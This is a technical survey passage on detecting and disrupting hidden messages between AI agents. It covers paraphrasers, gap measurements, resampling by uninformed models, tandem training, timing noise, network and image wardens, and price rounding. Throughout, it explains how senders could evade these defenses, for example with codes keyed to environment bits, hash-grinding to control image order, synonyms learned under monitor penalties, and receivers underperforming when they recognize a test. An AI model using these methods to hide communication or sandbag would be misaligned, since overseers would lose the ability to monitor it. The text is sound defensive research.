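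I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)

I_sen = U_sen(Y | X, Z) − U_sen(Y | X)

The gap is the difference between these improvements:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Suppose half of all applications deserve a loan, so either model gets 50 percent right by guessing. With a coded summary, the receiver gets 100 percent right and the sentinel gets 70 percent right from the finances. The receiver improves by 50 points and the sentinel by 20, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalized gap of 0.6, which means that 60 percent of what the receiver gains from the summary is unavailable to the sentinel.

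A paraphraser that removes the code but keeps the finances should bring both models to 70 percent, with no gap between them. One that keeps the code but blurs other content that both models need will lower both scores. Someone looking only at the receiver's accuracy would then wrongly conclude that the paraphraser had removed part of the code. The gap would stay about the same if the two scores fell by similar amounts.

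For the loan task, Anwar and colleagues trained a sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It made the correct decision for 68 percent of new summaries, close to the limit of about 70 percent. The table gives the gap in percentage points, which here is the receiver's accuracy minus the sentinel's.

| Where the signal was | Gap without paraphrasing | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
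|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| List style | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Near-synonyms | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Grammar | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Topics covered | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Interpretation of facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Before paraphrasing, the receiver was clearly more accurate than the sentinel on all six codes. After aggressive paraphrasing of the list-style code, the receiver's accuracy was 74 percent, only 8 points above that of the sentinel, which didn't know the code. For the two semantic codes, the gap between receiver and sentinel hardly changed. The sentinel's accuracy moved by at most 2.7 points between conditions, so nearly all the changes in the table come from changes in the receiver's accuracy.

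A negative gap means that the receiver did worse than a model that had never learned the code. In theory this shouldn't happen when the two models are equally capable, because the definition assumes that each uses its best possible strategy, and the receiver could always ignore the code and read the finances as the sentinel does. But this receiver had trained only on unaltered summaries, and it probably kept relying on a signal that the paraphraser had removed or reversed. A large negative gap therefore shows that the receiver was badly prepared for paraphrased text, and a better-prepared one might still get some information from it.

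Tailor and colleagues gave Claude-Haiku-4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 72 texts that contained hidden messages, and it recovered 5 of the messages. When they explained how to extract the hidden symbols, it recovered 57 from the same texts. Because preparation can make this much difference, a stricter test of a paraphraser would train the receiver on paraphrased summaries before measuring the gap. This would show whether a sender and receiver prepared for the defense could get around it.

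Researchers can also use the gap to design a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained one to minimize the gap on a different task.

### Choosing the comparison model

Knowing the nationality should account for a gap of about 30 points, but the gap for the heading code was 52, partly because the sentinel was only 48 percent accurate. The summaries in this code were longer and more hedged than those it had trained on, and it tended to accept every application. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65 percent, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. If rewriting helped as much with the aggressively paraphrased summaries, their gap would fall from 13 points to about −4 and would no longer suggest that some of the signal had survived.

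Paraphrasing didn't help with the code that changed the topics. Some of those summaries expressed doubts with no basis in the application. These misled the sentinel, but the receiver had learned to ignore them. Anwar and colleagues therefore regard the larger gap for this code as real.

If the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, a gap can appear even when the text contains no code. Suppose the text includes a noisy measurement that lets a competent receiver guess the answer correctly 69 percent of the time. A sentinel that can't interpret the measurement and always gives the same answer will be right half the time, which leaves a gap of 19 points.

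A stronger model isn't always a better sentinel. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked other models to find a secret in it. After the most training, the normalized gap was 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 1.00 with the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, perhaps because of its safety training, so the text didn't help it find the secret. GPT-4.1 could read much of the cipher, possibly because it came from the same family as the sender.

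This makes it hard for a defender to choose a sentinel. A sentinel that refuses to read a suspicious text makes the code look stronger than it is, while one that can read the code makes the gap disappear. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the gap with several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists even with very capable sentinels, a hidden code becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in skill.

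The sentinel has to be as trustworthy as an auditor. The receiver can also distort the result by deliberately doing badly if it recognizes the test. However, exactly closing the gap between its score and the sentinel's is hard if the defender keeps the sentinel's identity secret.

### Choosing the question

The gap depends on what models do with a text, so even perfectly secure steganography, which doesn't make the text look unusual, produces a gap if the payload helps the receiver with the task. A payload that doesn't help with the task produces no gap, so if a loan summary secretly told two agents where to meet, a test based on loan decisions would miss it.

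Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this with written solutions to math and science problems, scrambling the words but leaving the numbers readable. The sentinel could still work out most of the answers from the numbers, so the gap was close to zero when the task was to answer the problem. They had also inserted remarks showing awareness of a test into some solutions. The gap was large when the task was to detect these remarks in the same kind of scrambled text.

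A defender can ask several questions about each text, but Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a sender can construct a text with no gap on any of them and a positive gap on some other question. In the proof, the sender takes a random bit unrelated to the listed questions and encrypts it with a key that only the sender and receiver have. The receiver can read the bit and the sentinel can't, but the bit doesn't help the receiver answer any question on the list. Adding questions still helps, because each new one can only reduce the set of payloads that go unnoticed. A defender with a specific worry, such as a coordinated attempt to disable monitoring, can choose questions about it.

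Even the right question can fail if the test leaves out something that the models would know in real use. Let Y be the answer, either 0 or 1, and let W be a random bit from the models' surroundings that the defender doesn't include in the test. The sender encrypts

S = Y ⊕ W

which is 0 if Y and W are the same and 1 if they differ. Without W, the receiver learns nothing from S, because either value of S is equally likely whatever the answer is. The gap is therefore zero. Once the receiver can see W, it can combine the two bits and recover Y exactly.

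For agents that can browse the web or use other software, W could be almost anything they find there. It could also be a clue about whether they are in a test. A defender who measures the gap in an isolated copy of the system could then find no hidden information in texts that become useful to the receiver once it starts real work.

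## Replacing a model's choices with draws from another model

Paraphrasing doesn't remove a payload carried by the choice of what to say, so the defender has to change the choice itself. The simplest way is to discard it and draw again. Whether this helps depends on the information available to the model making the new draw.

### Why a second draw from the same model fails

Suppose a problem has four equally good solution methods, and an agent picks one of them to tell another agent which of four plans to follow. The choice carries 2 bits. If the defender deletes the solution and has the same model solve the problem again from the same context, the model picks the same method every time, because the context still contains the plan and the model still links each plan to the same method.

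A sloppier code survives just as well. Suppose the sender uses the right method 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. With four equally likely payloads, its choice carries 0.64 bits. Let M be the payload, c the rest of the context, A the first choice and A′ the second. Both draws come from the same distribution, P(a | c, M), and therefore

I(M; A′ | c) = I(M; A | c)

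The second draw also carries 0.64 bits. Drawing several times and taking a vote, as developers often do to improve accuracy, is worse than doing nothing. A defender who drew ten solutions and kept the most common method would end up with the intended one about 98 percent of the time, which would raise the leak to roughly 1.9 bits.

A second draw erases only a payload that sits in the sampling itself, which re-running outputs from a fixed seed would also catch.

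Information in the context can shift a model's choices even if nobody has trained it to use a code. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favored one wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. The study selected 40 questions where the note made that wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common, and for each question it used a chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the note. Redrawing the answers with the note still in place would have reproduced the bias.

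### Letting an uninformed model choose

The new draw has to come from a model that doesn't know the payload, or from the original model in a context that no longer contains it. The choice of method then carries no information about the payload. This holds even if that model strongly favors one of the four methods, because the receiver would see the same preference whatever the payload was.

If the uninformed model chooses only half the time, and picks evenly among the methods, the intended method still appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The receiver sees a wrong one with probability e = 0.375. For a choice among q options where all errors are equally likely, the capacity is

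C = log₂ q − H(e) − e log₂(q − 1)

a formula that Rinberg and colleagues also use. With four methods, it gives 2 − 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.45 bits, so replacing half the choices removes 77 percent of the capacity.

| Choices the uninformed model makes | Bits per choice if the receiver can't tell who chose | Bits per choice if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 0.45 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
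| All | 0 | 0 |

The last column may be the more realistic one, since a weaker model's writing is often easy to recognize.

*Hand and Brain*, by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, reports that letting an uninformed model influence each choice cut channel capacity on a synthetic mathematics task from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with accuracy at 0.96. At those rates, a 100-bit payload would need at least 1,250 decisions instead of 47. The paper gives less complete results for trained language models, reporting a bit error rate above zero and a minor loss of accuracy. How much the defense helps there depends on the error rate. If the receiver got one bit in a hundred wrong, a binary channel would keep 92 percent of its capacity.

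Even an honest model could accidentally pass on some of the payload if it has read it. Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. The model tended to write different arguments depending on whether the name suggested a Black woman or a white man, although models almost never mention such influences. The defender therefore has to withhold the payload from the replacement model, which is awkward when the task depends on it. For example, a model can't decide how to assess a loan applicant without reading the application.

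A copy of the sender with a clean context lacks the facts that came from the sender's context, but it shares the sender's weights and any plan stored in them. It might also continue a code it recognizes in the text so far. A different, trusted model is safer on both counts. But if the same trusted model chooses for a whole group of agents, their outputs will all reflect its preferences, which makes tacit coordination easier.

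Even a model that has never seen the payload can pick it up from what the sender has already written. Macar and colleagues cut off their biased chains of thought after each sentence, removed the professor's note and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The model reached the professor's answer more often when it started from more of the biased text. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. A new draw in the middle of a solution can therefore repeat information leaked in the earlier text, although it can't add to it. To prevent this, the defender could replace choices from the beginning or show the uninformed model only the task. With the second option, the model's choice might not fit the work so far.

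The sender may also ignore the replacement. In a different experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to change models' decisions about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences from other models had no effect on the surrounding text in about 26 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 11 percent for sentences the model had itself produced at that point. None of these models was protecting a hidden signal. If a sender went back to its own method in a quarter of cases, and the receiver could see the change of plan, the four-method channel would still carry half a bit per choice. The defender would have to treat every change of plan as a new choice and replace that as well.

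### Tandem training

A second model can also take over some of the choices during training. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to keep the reasoning of strong models understandable to weaker ones. The method pairs the model in training, called the senior, with a junior, usually weaker, whose weights stay fixed. A coin toss before each word decides which of them writes it. Training reinforces the senior's behavior only in answers that are correct. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the answer will probably be wrong, so the senior learns to reason in a way that the junior can continue at any point.

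The idea comes from chess. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) put a strong and a weak program on the same side and tossed a coin before each move to decide which one played. Their best agent for this game won only 14 percent of the points against Leela, a superhuman chess program, in ordinary chess. It won about 66 percent when it and Leela each had the same weak partner, so working well with a weak partner is evidently a different skill from playing well alone.

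West and colleagues tested tandem training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using small models from the Llama 2 family. The senior, which had been trained on the problems, solved 39 percent of the test set, while the junior, which had not, solved 24 percent. The senior had also learned from its training data to repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets. The share of its answers containing these brackets fell from 99 percent before tandem training to zero after 20 updates. In a control run with ordinary reinforcement learning, the share stayed at 99 percent throughout, so the junior's involvement caused the drop.

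The senior's accuracy was 33 percent after those 20 updates and later settled around 30 percent. Much of this loss had little to do with the junior, since accuracy in the control run also fell, from 40 to 34 percent. West and colleagues think the cause was their simple training method, which threw away wrong answers and so taught the senior mostly from easy problems. When they also let the senior learn from wrong answers and gave less weight to the junior's words, accuracy stayed at about 40 percent and the brackets still disappeared. The control run used the simpler method, so it doesn't show how well ordinary training would have done with the same improvements.

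The senior also adapted to juniors that wrote in other languages. It stopped writing in English within 50 updates when the junior used German, French or Serbian, and within 80 when the junior used Bulgarian. Its accuracy fell more in these pairings. With the French junior, its accuracy ended between 22 and 24 percent, or above 30 percent with the improved method.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and competition mathematics. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training. They tested each trained senior alone and then with the junior writing every other step. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

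| Training | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for drifting away from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The two seniors without the penalty did about equally well alone, given standard errors of roughly 2 points. With the junior, the tandem-trained senior did better on all four sets of problems. Its next word was also slightly easier for the junior to predict. Ordinary training had led the model to use a lot of headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, whereas tandem training led it to use more phrases that connect one step to the next.

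Neither experiment tested a hidden signal. The angle brackets were a visible quirk that carried no hidden information, so their disappearance shows only that training can remove a habit the junior lacks. The method could plausibly disrupt encoded reasoning. A model that stores an intermediate result in its wording will lose some of it when a junior that hasn't learned the code writes half the words, and the answer may then be wrong. But a two-way choice of wording that normally carries 1 bit would still carry about 0.19 bits, so a senior that repeated the result enough times could preserve it. If the hidden step helped the senior reach correct answers, training might reward the repetition.

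Tandem training doesn't discourage the four-method code. The junior can continue equally well from any of the four methods, so the senior earns the same reward whatever its choice tells another agent. The junior is also absent after training, so nothing disturbs the senior's choices in deployment. Jiao and colleagues add that success with the junior doesn't prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning, since the senior may be repairing the junior's mistakes. West and colleagues warn that models whose work is easier to continue might also collude more effectively, and that private codes could emerge if both partners learn.

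The last column of the table is the most useful result for a defender who wants to keep using an uninformed model after training. It suggests that a strong model can learn to perform almost as well when another model writes half its steps. But these two models started out identical, and both could read the whole problem. A defender would usually face a larger gap in ability between the two models, and would sometimes have to hide part of the problem from the weaker one.

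### The second model has to choose well

An uninformed model removes the payload by replacing the stronger model's decisions, but those decisions may be the reason for using the stronger model. Suppose a task has ten decision points, a single bad choice ruins the result, and the stronger model never makes one. If the weaker model picks a workable option 90 percent of the time at each point, using it for all ten decisions lowers the success rate to 35 percent. Using it for five gives 59 percent but leaves the payload intact in the other five.

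Two models given the same text often choose the same next token. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Given the same text, the small model predicted a different next token from the large one 11 percent of the time. Most of these differences were harmless variations in wording, and 4.9 percent of all tokens changed the meaning or the logic. Yet on AIME, a mathematics competition, the large model was 4.8 times as accurate as the small one. When the large model supplied about 13 percent of the tokens, the small model's accuracy rose to 4.6 times its original level, which nearly closed the gap.

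This is a problem for the defense, because a payload in the content of a text has to be encoded in the same few places, where the text could continue in different ways. *Thought Anchors* (2025) similarly reports that sentences in which a model makes a plan or deals with uncertainty affect the outcome more than sentences in which it calculates or recalls facts. If the weaker model writes only the calculations, both the quality of the work and the payload are preserved.

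Some of these forks don't affect quality. Any of the four methods would have led to a correct answer, so a defender could let a weak model choose among them without lowering quality. But it is hard to know which forks are like this. A weak model may not be able to tell four good methods from one good method and three that fail, just as a weak paraphraser may not know whether it can safely swap two function calls.

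The stronger model could list the methods that would work and the weaker one could pick from them at random, but the sender would then control the list. By claiming that only one method works, it can decide the outcome and still send 2 bits. If the defender requires at least two methods, the sender can send at most 1 bit, and with three the maximum is 0.42 bits. These figures assume that the receiver sees only the final pick and not the list. If a problem really has only one workable method, the sender has no choice it can use to hide a message, but the defender must either trust the sender's claim or check it with a model that is nearly as capable.

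Even a good replacement can hurt performance if the stronger model can't build on text it didn't write. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted 15 open models while they worked on math problems that all of them could solve, and inserted reasoning about a different problem. On average, the models recovered and reached the right answer 75 percent of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered in only 33 percent of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98 percent. A replacement that concerned the right problem should do less damage. Still, the spread between models means a defender can't infer from a model's test scores how well it will cope with having its choices replaced.

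## Noise in images, timing and numbers

Timing, images and numbers can usually vary within some range without making a difference to an honest user. A sender can hide information in that variation, and a defender can add noise within the same range. The defender needs no model to delay a message by a second or round a price to the nearest dollar, whereas replacing an agent's choice of method requires a second model that can choose well.

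### Randomized clocks

Around 1990, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation were building a security kernel that would let programs with access to secrets share a VAX computer with programs that had no such access. The programs couldn't read each other's data, but they shared a bus, the connection between the processors and the memory. A program with secrets could send a 1 by flooding the bus with requests and a 0 by leaving it free. A program on another processor could read the signal by timing its own requests. The channel carried 1,000 bits per second.

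Wei-Ming Hu countered this with fuzzy time, which makes every clock available to a program inaccurate. The kernel holds all events that could serve as clock ticks, such as timer signals and data arriving from a disk, and delivers them in batches at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender doesn't know when the receiver's next reading starts. Using more than two levels of bus traffic helps the sender only a little, because the bits per reading grow with the logarithm of the number of levels.

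Hu reported that less than 10 bits per second remained. But Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, points out that this figure came from testing an attack on the real system. It is therefore only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, and a cleverer attack might exceed it. A mathematical model by Trostle (1993) predicted roughly 50 bits per second, fast enough to send a 100-bit payload in two seconds.

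Fuzzy time took up 5 to 6 percent of processor time in its developers' benchmarks. Gray objects that these benchmarks left out waiting time. A disk request waits for one random tick and the reply for another, which could slow down a database considerably. Programs that control machinery in real time can't use fuzzy time because they need an accurate clock. Fuzzy time also used more than 1,400 random bits per second, so its designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator. A sender that could predict the generator's output would undo much of the protection.

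Gray proposed an alternative whose capacity is easy to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decides whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take turns in fixed time slots. When they take turns, the sender can't affect the receiver's speed. With 100 distinguishable levels of traffic, the channel carries just under 700 bits per second if the processors always compete, and the capacity falls almost in proportion to the share of time they do. To get it below 10 bits per second, the processors would have to take turns more than 98 percent of the time. On a machine with four processors, each would then get little more than a quarter of the bus even when the other three were idle. Capacity falls this slowly because the protected intervals all look the same to the receiver, so it can mostly ignore them, just as a reader can ignore a warden's replacements when they are easy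 to recognize.

### Randomized acknowledgments

A similar leak arises when a system without secrets sends data to one that has them. The first system needs acknowledgments to know that its messages arrived, and the second can hide bits in how long it takes to send them. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how fast this channel is. Suppose an acknowledgment can take a time δ to send a 0 or 2δ to send a 1. The number N(k) of different messages that fit into a total time k is

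N(k) = N(k − δ) + N(k − 2δ)

because every message ends in either a 0 or a 1. This is the Fibonacci recurrence, so the number of messages grows by the golden ratio, about 1.618, with every δ. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or 0.69 bits, per δ. Allowing longer delays as further symbols raises it toward 1 bit per δ. If δ is one millisecond, the channel can carry up to 1,000 bits per second.

Their solution, the Pump, is a trusted buffer between the two systems. It stores each incoming message, waits for a random time and sends the acknowledgment itself. The average wait depends on how quickly the secret system has handled its recent messages. An honest user loses almost no speed, since messages can't go through faster than the secret system handles them. A dishonest secret system can still signal by changing its pace, but it has to do so over many messages to shift the average. For a buffer that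 holds n messages, the worst-case capacity falls to 1/n of its former value, so a buffer of 100 would cut 1,000 bits per second to 10. Kang and Moskowitz derived this bound from three attacks on the Pump, relying partly on judgment for one of them, so a better attack might exceed it. *Network covert channels*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, describes timing codes that could survive pumps and random delays at lower data rates.

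The distribution of the random delay matters as well as its average. Suppose an agent sends a message either at once or after two seconds, and the defender adds a random delay of up to one second. Messages sent at once arrive within one second and the others take at least two, so the receiver can always tell them apart. If the added delay can be anything up to ten seconds, the receiver can identify the signal only when the total is below two seconds or above ten, which happens 20 percent of the time. This leaves 0.2 bits per message and delays messages by five seconds on average. But a sender willing to wait more than ten seconds can still signal without error. Kang and Moskowitz therefore drew their delays from an exponential distribution, which has no maximum.

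### Normalizing network traffic

Random changes to a data packet can break a network protocol, because most parts of the packet have a precise meaning. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) instead use the protocol's specification to work out what a warden can change safely. They look for a level of accuracy that users will accept and that destroys hidden messages. In an image this level depends on human eyesight, but in a protocol the specification determines it, so a warden can be confident that it has completely removed certain channels.

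In *NetWarden*, Xing, Kang and Chen built such a warden into a network switch. The switch clears unused fields and replaces packet identifiers with random numbers. It also replaces each connection's starting sequence number and, because later packets count up from that number, shifts their sequence numbers by the same amount. The table shows how much a sender could hide in four fields.

| Field | Without the defense | With the defense |
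|---|---|---|
| Packet identifier | 16 bits per packet | 0 |
| Starting sequence number | 32 bits per connection | 0 |
| Acknowledgment number | 11 bits per packet | 0 |
| Receive window | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |

The receive window tells the other computer how much data it may send, so the switch can't simply overwrite it. With 2 bits per packet, leaking a 2,048-bit encryption key takes 1,024 packets instead of 128.

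The switch also delayed packets at random to disrupt codes based on timing. The receiver's success rate fell from almost 100 percent, for the strongest signals, to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. In a long transfer, the delays reduced the sending rate by 25 percent. Xing and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost speed by having the switch send early acknowledgments, which made the network seem faster to the sending computer. The processing added at most about 100 nanoseconds per packet.

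If a warden always changes the same fields, a sender can hide messages in the others. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) warns of hidden channels that adjust automatically to get past a filter, and argues for wardens that vary their filtering too.

### Fragile and robust signals in images

A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. The simplest codes replace the lowest binary digit of these numbers, since nobody can see the difference between 142 and 143. Such a code is fragile because almost any processing changes the lowest digits.

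*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for everything a company's AI agents send out, including images. The paper's tests compared ways of rounding the colors in one small artificial image. The table shows the share of hidden bits the receiver got right, where 50 percent is chance.

| Treatment | Bits in the lowest digit | Bits in the second-lowest digit | Largest change to a color value |
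|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Round to 128 levels | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Round to 64 levels | 51% | 50% | 2 |
| Round to 32 levels | 51% | 51% | 4 |
| Round one randomly chosen color to 128 levels | 83% | 100% | 1 |

Rounding to 64 levels defeated both codes without a visible change. A sender could move to the third digit, and the defender could respond by rounding to 32 levels, but each step doubles the largest change. According to Metere, the changes at 32 levels are at the limit of what people can see.

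Rounding only a random part of the image did much worse than rounding all of it. When two-thirds of the values stay the same and the rest are equally likely to give a right or wrong bit, the receiver gets 2/3 + 1/6, or 83 percent, of the bits right. By the capacity formula for random bit flips, that leaves 0.35 bits per pixel. The test image had 16,384 pixels, so a sender with a good error-correcting code could still hide about 5,700 bits in it.

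More robust codes spread each bit over many pixels. Suppose a sender shifts 10,000 pixels by one level each, up or down in a pattern that the receiver knows. Noise that typically changes a pixel by 10 levels hides the shift in any single pixel. But when the receiver adds up the shifts according to the pattern, the signal totals 10,000 and the noise only about 10 × √10,000, or 1,000. The picture's own detail also interferes, but a good decoder can filter out much of it. To mask the signal, the defender would have to add noise ten times stronger, which would ruin the picture.

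Spreading a message more thinly can also make it easier to disrupt. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that when a message is hidden without a secret key, the number of errors needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the size of the cover, the image or other file that holds it. In an image with a hundred times as many pixels, the defender would need at most about ten times as many errors, or a tenth of the error rate. This helps the defender against models that share no key, for example because they are improvising a code for the first time.

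### Cleaning images with generative models

Ordinary compression and filtering don't work well against robust codes. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that older cleaning methods remove older codes but noticeably degrade the image, and fail against codes made by neural networks. Researchers have therefore turned to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds noise to the suspect image and has the model reconstruct it. The model keeps the main shapes but generates new fine detail unrelated to the hidden pattern.

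*Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) tested this on robust watermarks. The decoder read every watermark when no diffusion steps were applied, and its success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps, to a few percent after full treatment. Some marks must have survived, although the paper suggests that some of these reads were lucky guesses. One of the watermarks, StegaStamp, carried 56 bits, and a random guess at 56 bits is right about once in 70 quadrillion tries. A sender that repeats a payload in enough images can therefore still deliver it.

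Regeneration changes an image more than rounding does. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) measured the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in which higher values mean smaller changes. The average was 29.7 decibels for StegaStamp and 30 to 32 for two other watermarks, TrustMark and VINE. A ratio of 30 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 8 out of 255 in each color value. The paper reports that people usually couldn't tell the original and regenerated images apart, because edges stayed almost the same and most of the change was in fine texture. That is good enough for a holiday photo, but a medical scan or a screenshot of small print may contain information in the fine detail that the model replaces.

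A defender can apply these methods to every image without first deciding which are suspicious. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) describes defenses that treat all incoming images as untrusted. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for watermarks, lists a variant that regenerates an image several times, which could reduce the few percent that survive one pass.

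None of these treatments removes a signal hidden in what the picture shows, and even its overall brightness can carry one. Metere's filter rounds the average brightness of each image to one of eight levels, which still allows 3 bits per image. Two levels would allow at most 1 bit, and a single level would give a dark chart and a bright one the same average brightness.

The order in which an agent sends several images is another channel. Four images can be sent in 24 orders, enough for 4.6 bits. Metere sorts the images by a hash, a number computed from each file's contents, but a sender that controls the files can still choose the order. It can vary irrelevant details until the hashes sort the way it wants, which for four images takes about 24 tries on average. Metere is therefore too optimistic in considering the channel closed unless someone breaks the hash function. If the defender shuffled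 the images at random, the sender could not control the order.

### Prices, bids and tool calls

Agents that trade or share data also exchange numbers, often with more digits than anyone needs. Suppose an honest agent would quote $1,043.27, and a colluding one can move the price by up to $10 either way without attracting attention. The defender rounds each price before passing it on.

| Price rounded to the nearest | Different prices the sender can produce | Most it can hide, in bits |
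|---|---|---|
| Cent | 2,001 | 11.0 |
| Dollar | 21 | 4.4 |
| 10 dollars | 3 | 1.6 |
| 50 dollars | 1 | 0 |

Rounding, unlike paraphrasing, limits how much information an agent can hide whatever code it uses, because a choice among k possible outputs can carry at most log₂ k bits. The defender also doesn't need to understand why the agent chose a particular price.

Rounding still lets an agent send information when its honest price is near a rounding boundary. With rounding to the nearest $10, a quote of $1,044.99 becomes $1,040 and a quote of $1,045.01 becomes $1,050, so an agent whose honest price is close to $1,045 can send a full bit by moving it two cents. If the defender adds jitter, a random amount between −$5 and $5, before rounding, the two quotes become $1,050 with probabilities of 49.9 and 50.1 percent, and the channel carries about three millionths of a bit. The jittered price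 is still right on average, but it can be off by almost $10 instead of $5. The defender should draw the random amount only once per quote, for the same reason that a warden should send every reader the same rewrite.

Whether an error of $10 matters depends on the task. It probably makes no difference to a sales forecast that is usually wrong by $100. In an auction, rounding to the nearest $10 would turn bids of $1,043.27 and $1,041.80 into a tie at $1,040, and jitter could make the lower bid win. An invoice has to match the payment to the cent.

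Metere's filter treats the text and timing of agents' messages in a similar way. The tests used deliberately planted codes. Some of the filter's changes are harmless, such as deleting invisible characters or sorting the named fields of a tool call (an instruction that an agent sends to other software), since most software ignores their order. In 20 trials per code, these changes removed everything hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order, but nothing hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded data. Stricter settings removed those signals too, but they can also alter a carefully formatted table or hold up a legitimate attachment.

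Rounding send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it completely, but users waited longer for replies. The filter can't stop an agent from conveying one bit by sending nothing.

These tests are weak evidence about a sender that adapts. The company tested its product against 15 of its own codes, and its strongest sender only moved its bits up one digit. None of the codes used prices or bids, so the limits in the price example come from arithmetic, not from an experiment with trading agents.

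Noise is no use where a value has to be exact. Changing one character of a password, an account number or a file's checksum makes it useless, and changing one bit of a compressed or encrypted file can make the whole file unreadable. In some of these cases, the defender can have trusted software produce the value instead of the agent. If the agent reports a total, the software can add up the figures again. If the agent needs an arbitrary identifier, the software can assign a random one and substitute it wherever the agent's version appears, as NetWarden does with sequence numbers. Neither method works when every digit matters and only the agent can produce the value, such as a measurement from a sensor that it alone controls.

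## Hidden signals that arise in training

Researchers designed most of the codes that the defenses above had to remove. A model that finds its own code during training is closer to an adaptive sender, because training reinforces whichever signals get past the checks.

### How penalties select for less visible signals

Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model solves a task 95 percent of the time if it writes out its intermediate steps and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning contains a banned word. Writing out the steps with banned words earns −0.05 points on average, leaving them out earns 0.5, and writing them in other words earns 0.95. Training will favor the other words if the model ever tries them.

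Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, applied this kind of penalty to a small Qwen model. The model replaced banned symbols with look-alike characters, and banned words with synonyms or abbreviations. After being penalized for using certain names, it also replaced other names that had never been penalized.

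Schulz and colleagues point out that the reasoning in these runs stayed legible, so the model had evaded a word filter without disguising what it was doing. A paraphraser could help by restating the reasoning in ordinary words, which would keep the content but allow the filter to detect it again.

Arbitrary codes are much harder for a model to find. The post *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL* describes runs in which a model had to track a series of coin flips. Progress could stall even when replacing a single letter with any other letter would have raised the reward.

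This is probably because training can only reinforce what the model happens to write. If each training step samples 2,000 answers and a useful synonym appears in one answer in 100,000, it will appear about once every 50 steps. A code that appears in one answer in a billion will appear about once every 500,000 steps. Early codes will therefore tend to build on the ordinary meanings of words, which makes them easier for an attentive reader to follow.

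A signal can become more private with further training. In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, where nobody planted a code, the model at first conveyed an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. Anwar and colleagues explain that any capable reader could use this signal. The model switched to a signal that was more useful to itself than to an untrained auditor only after many more training steps.

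When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, it didn't learn to use tone on its own. They first had to spend 1,000 steps rewarding it for describing Welsh applicants positively and English ones negatively. After another 2,000 steps, the model made the right decision from its summaries 88 percent of the time, but so did the original model without this training. No private signal appeared, and training became unstable if they continued.

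Hidden messages between models can also emerge when the models are trained against a monitor, a finding Schulz and colleagues credit to *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024). Anwar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that some codes survive paraphrasing.

### Hidden messages are easier to learn than hidden reasoning

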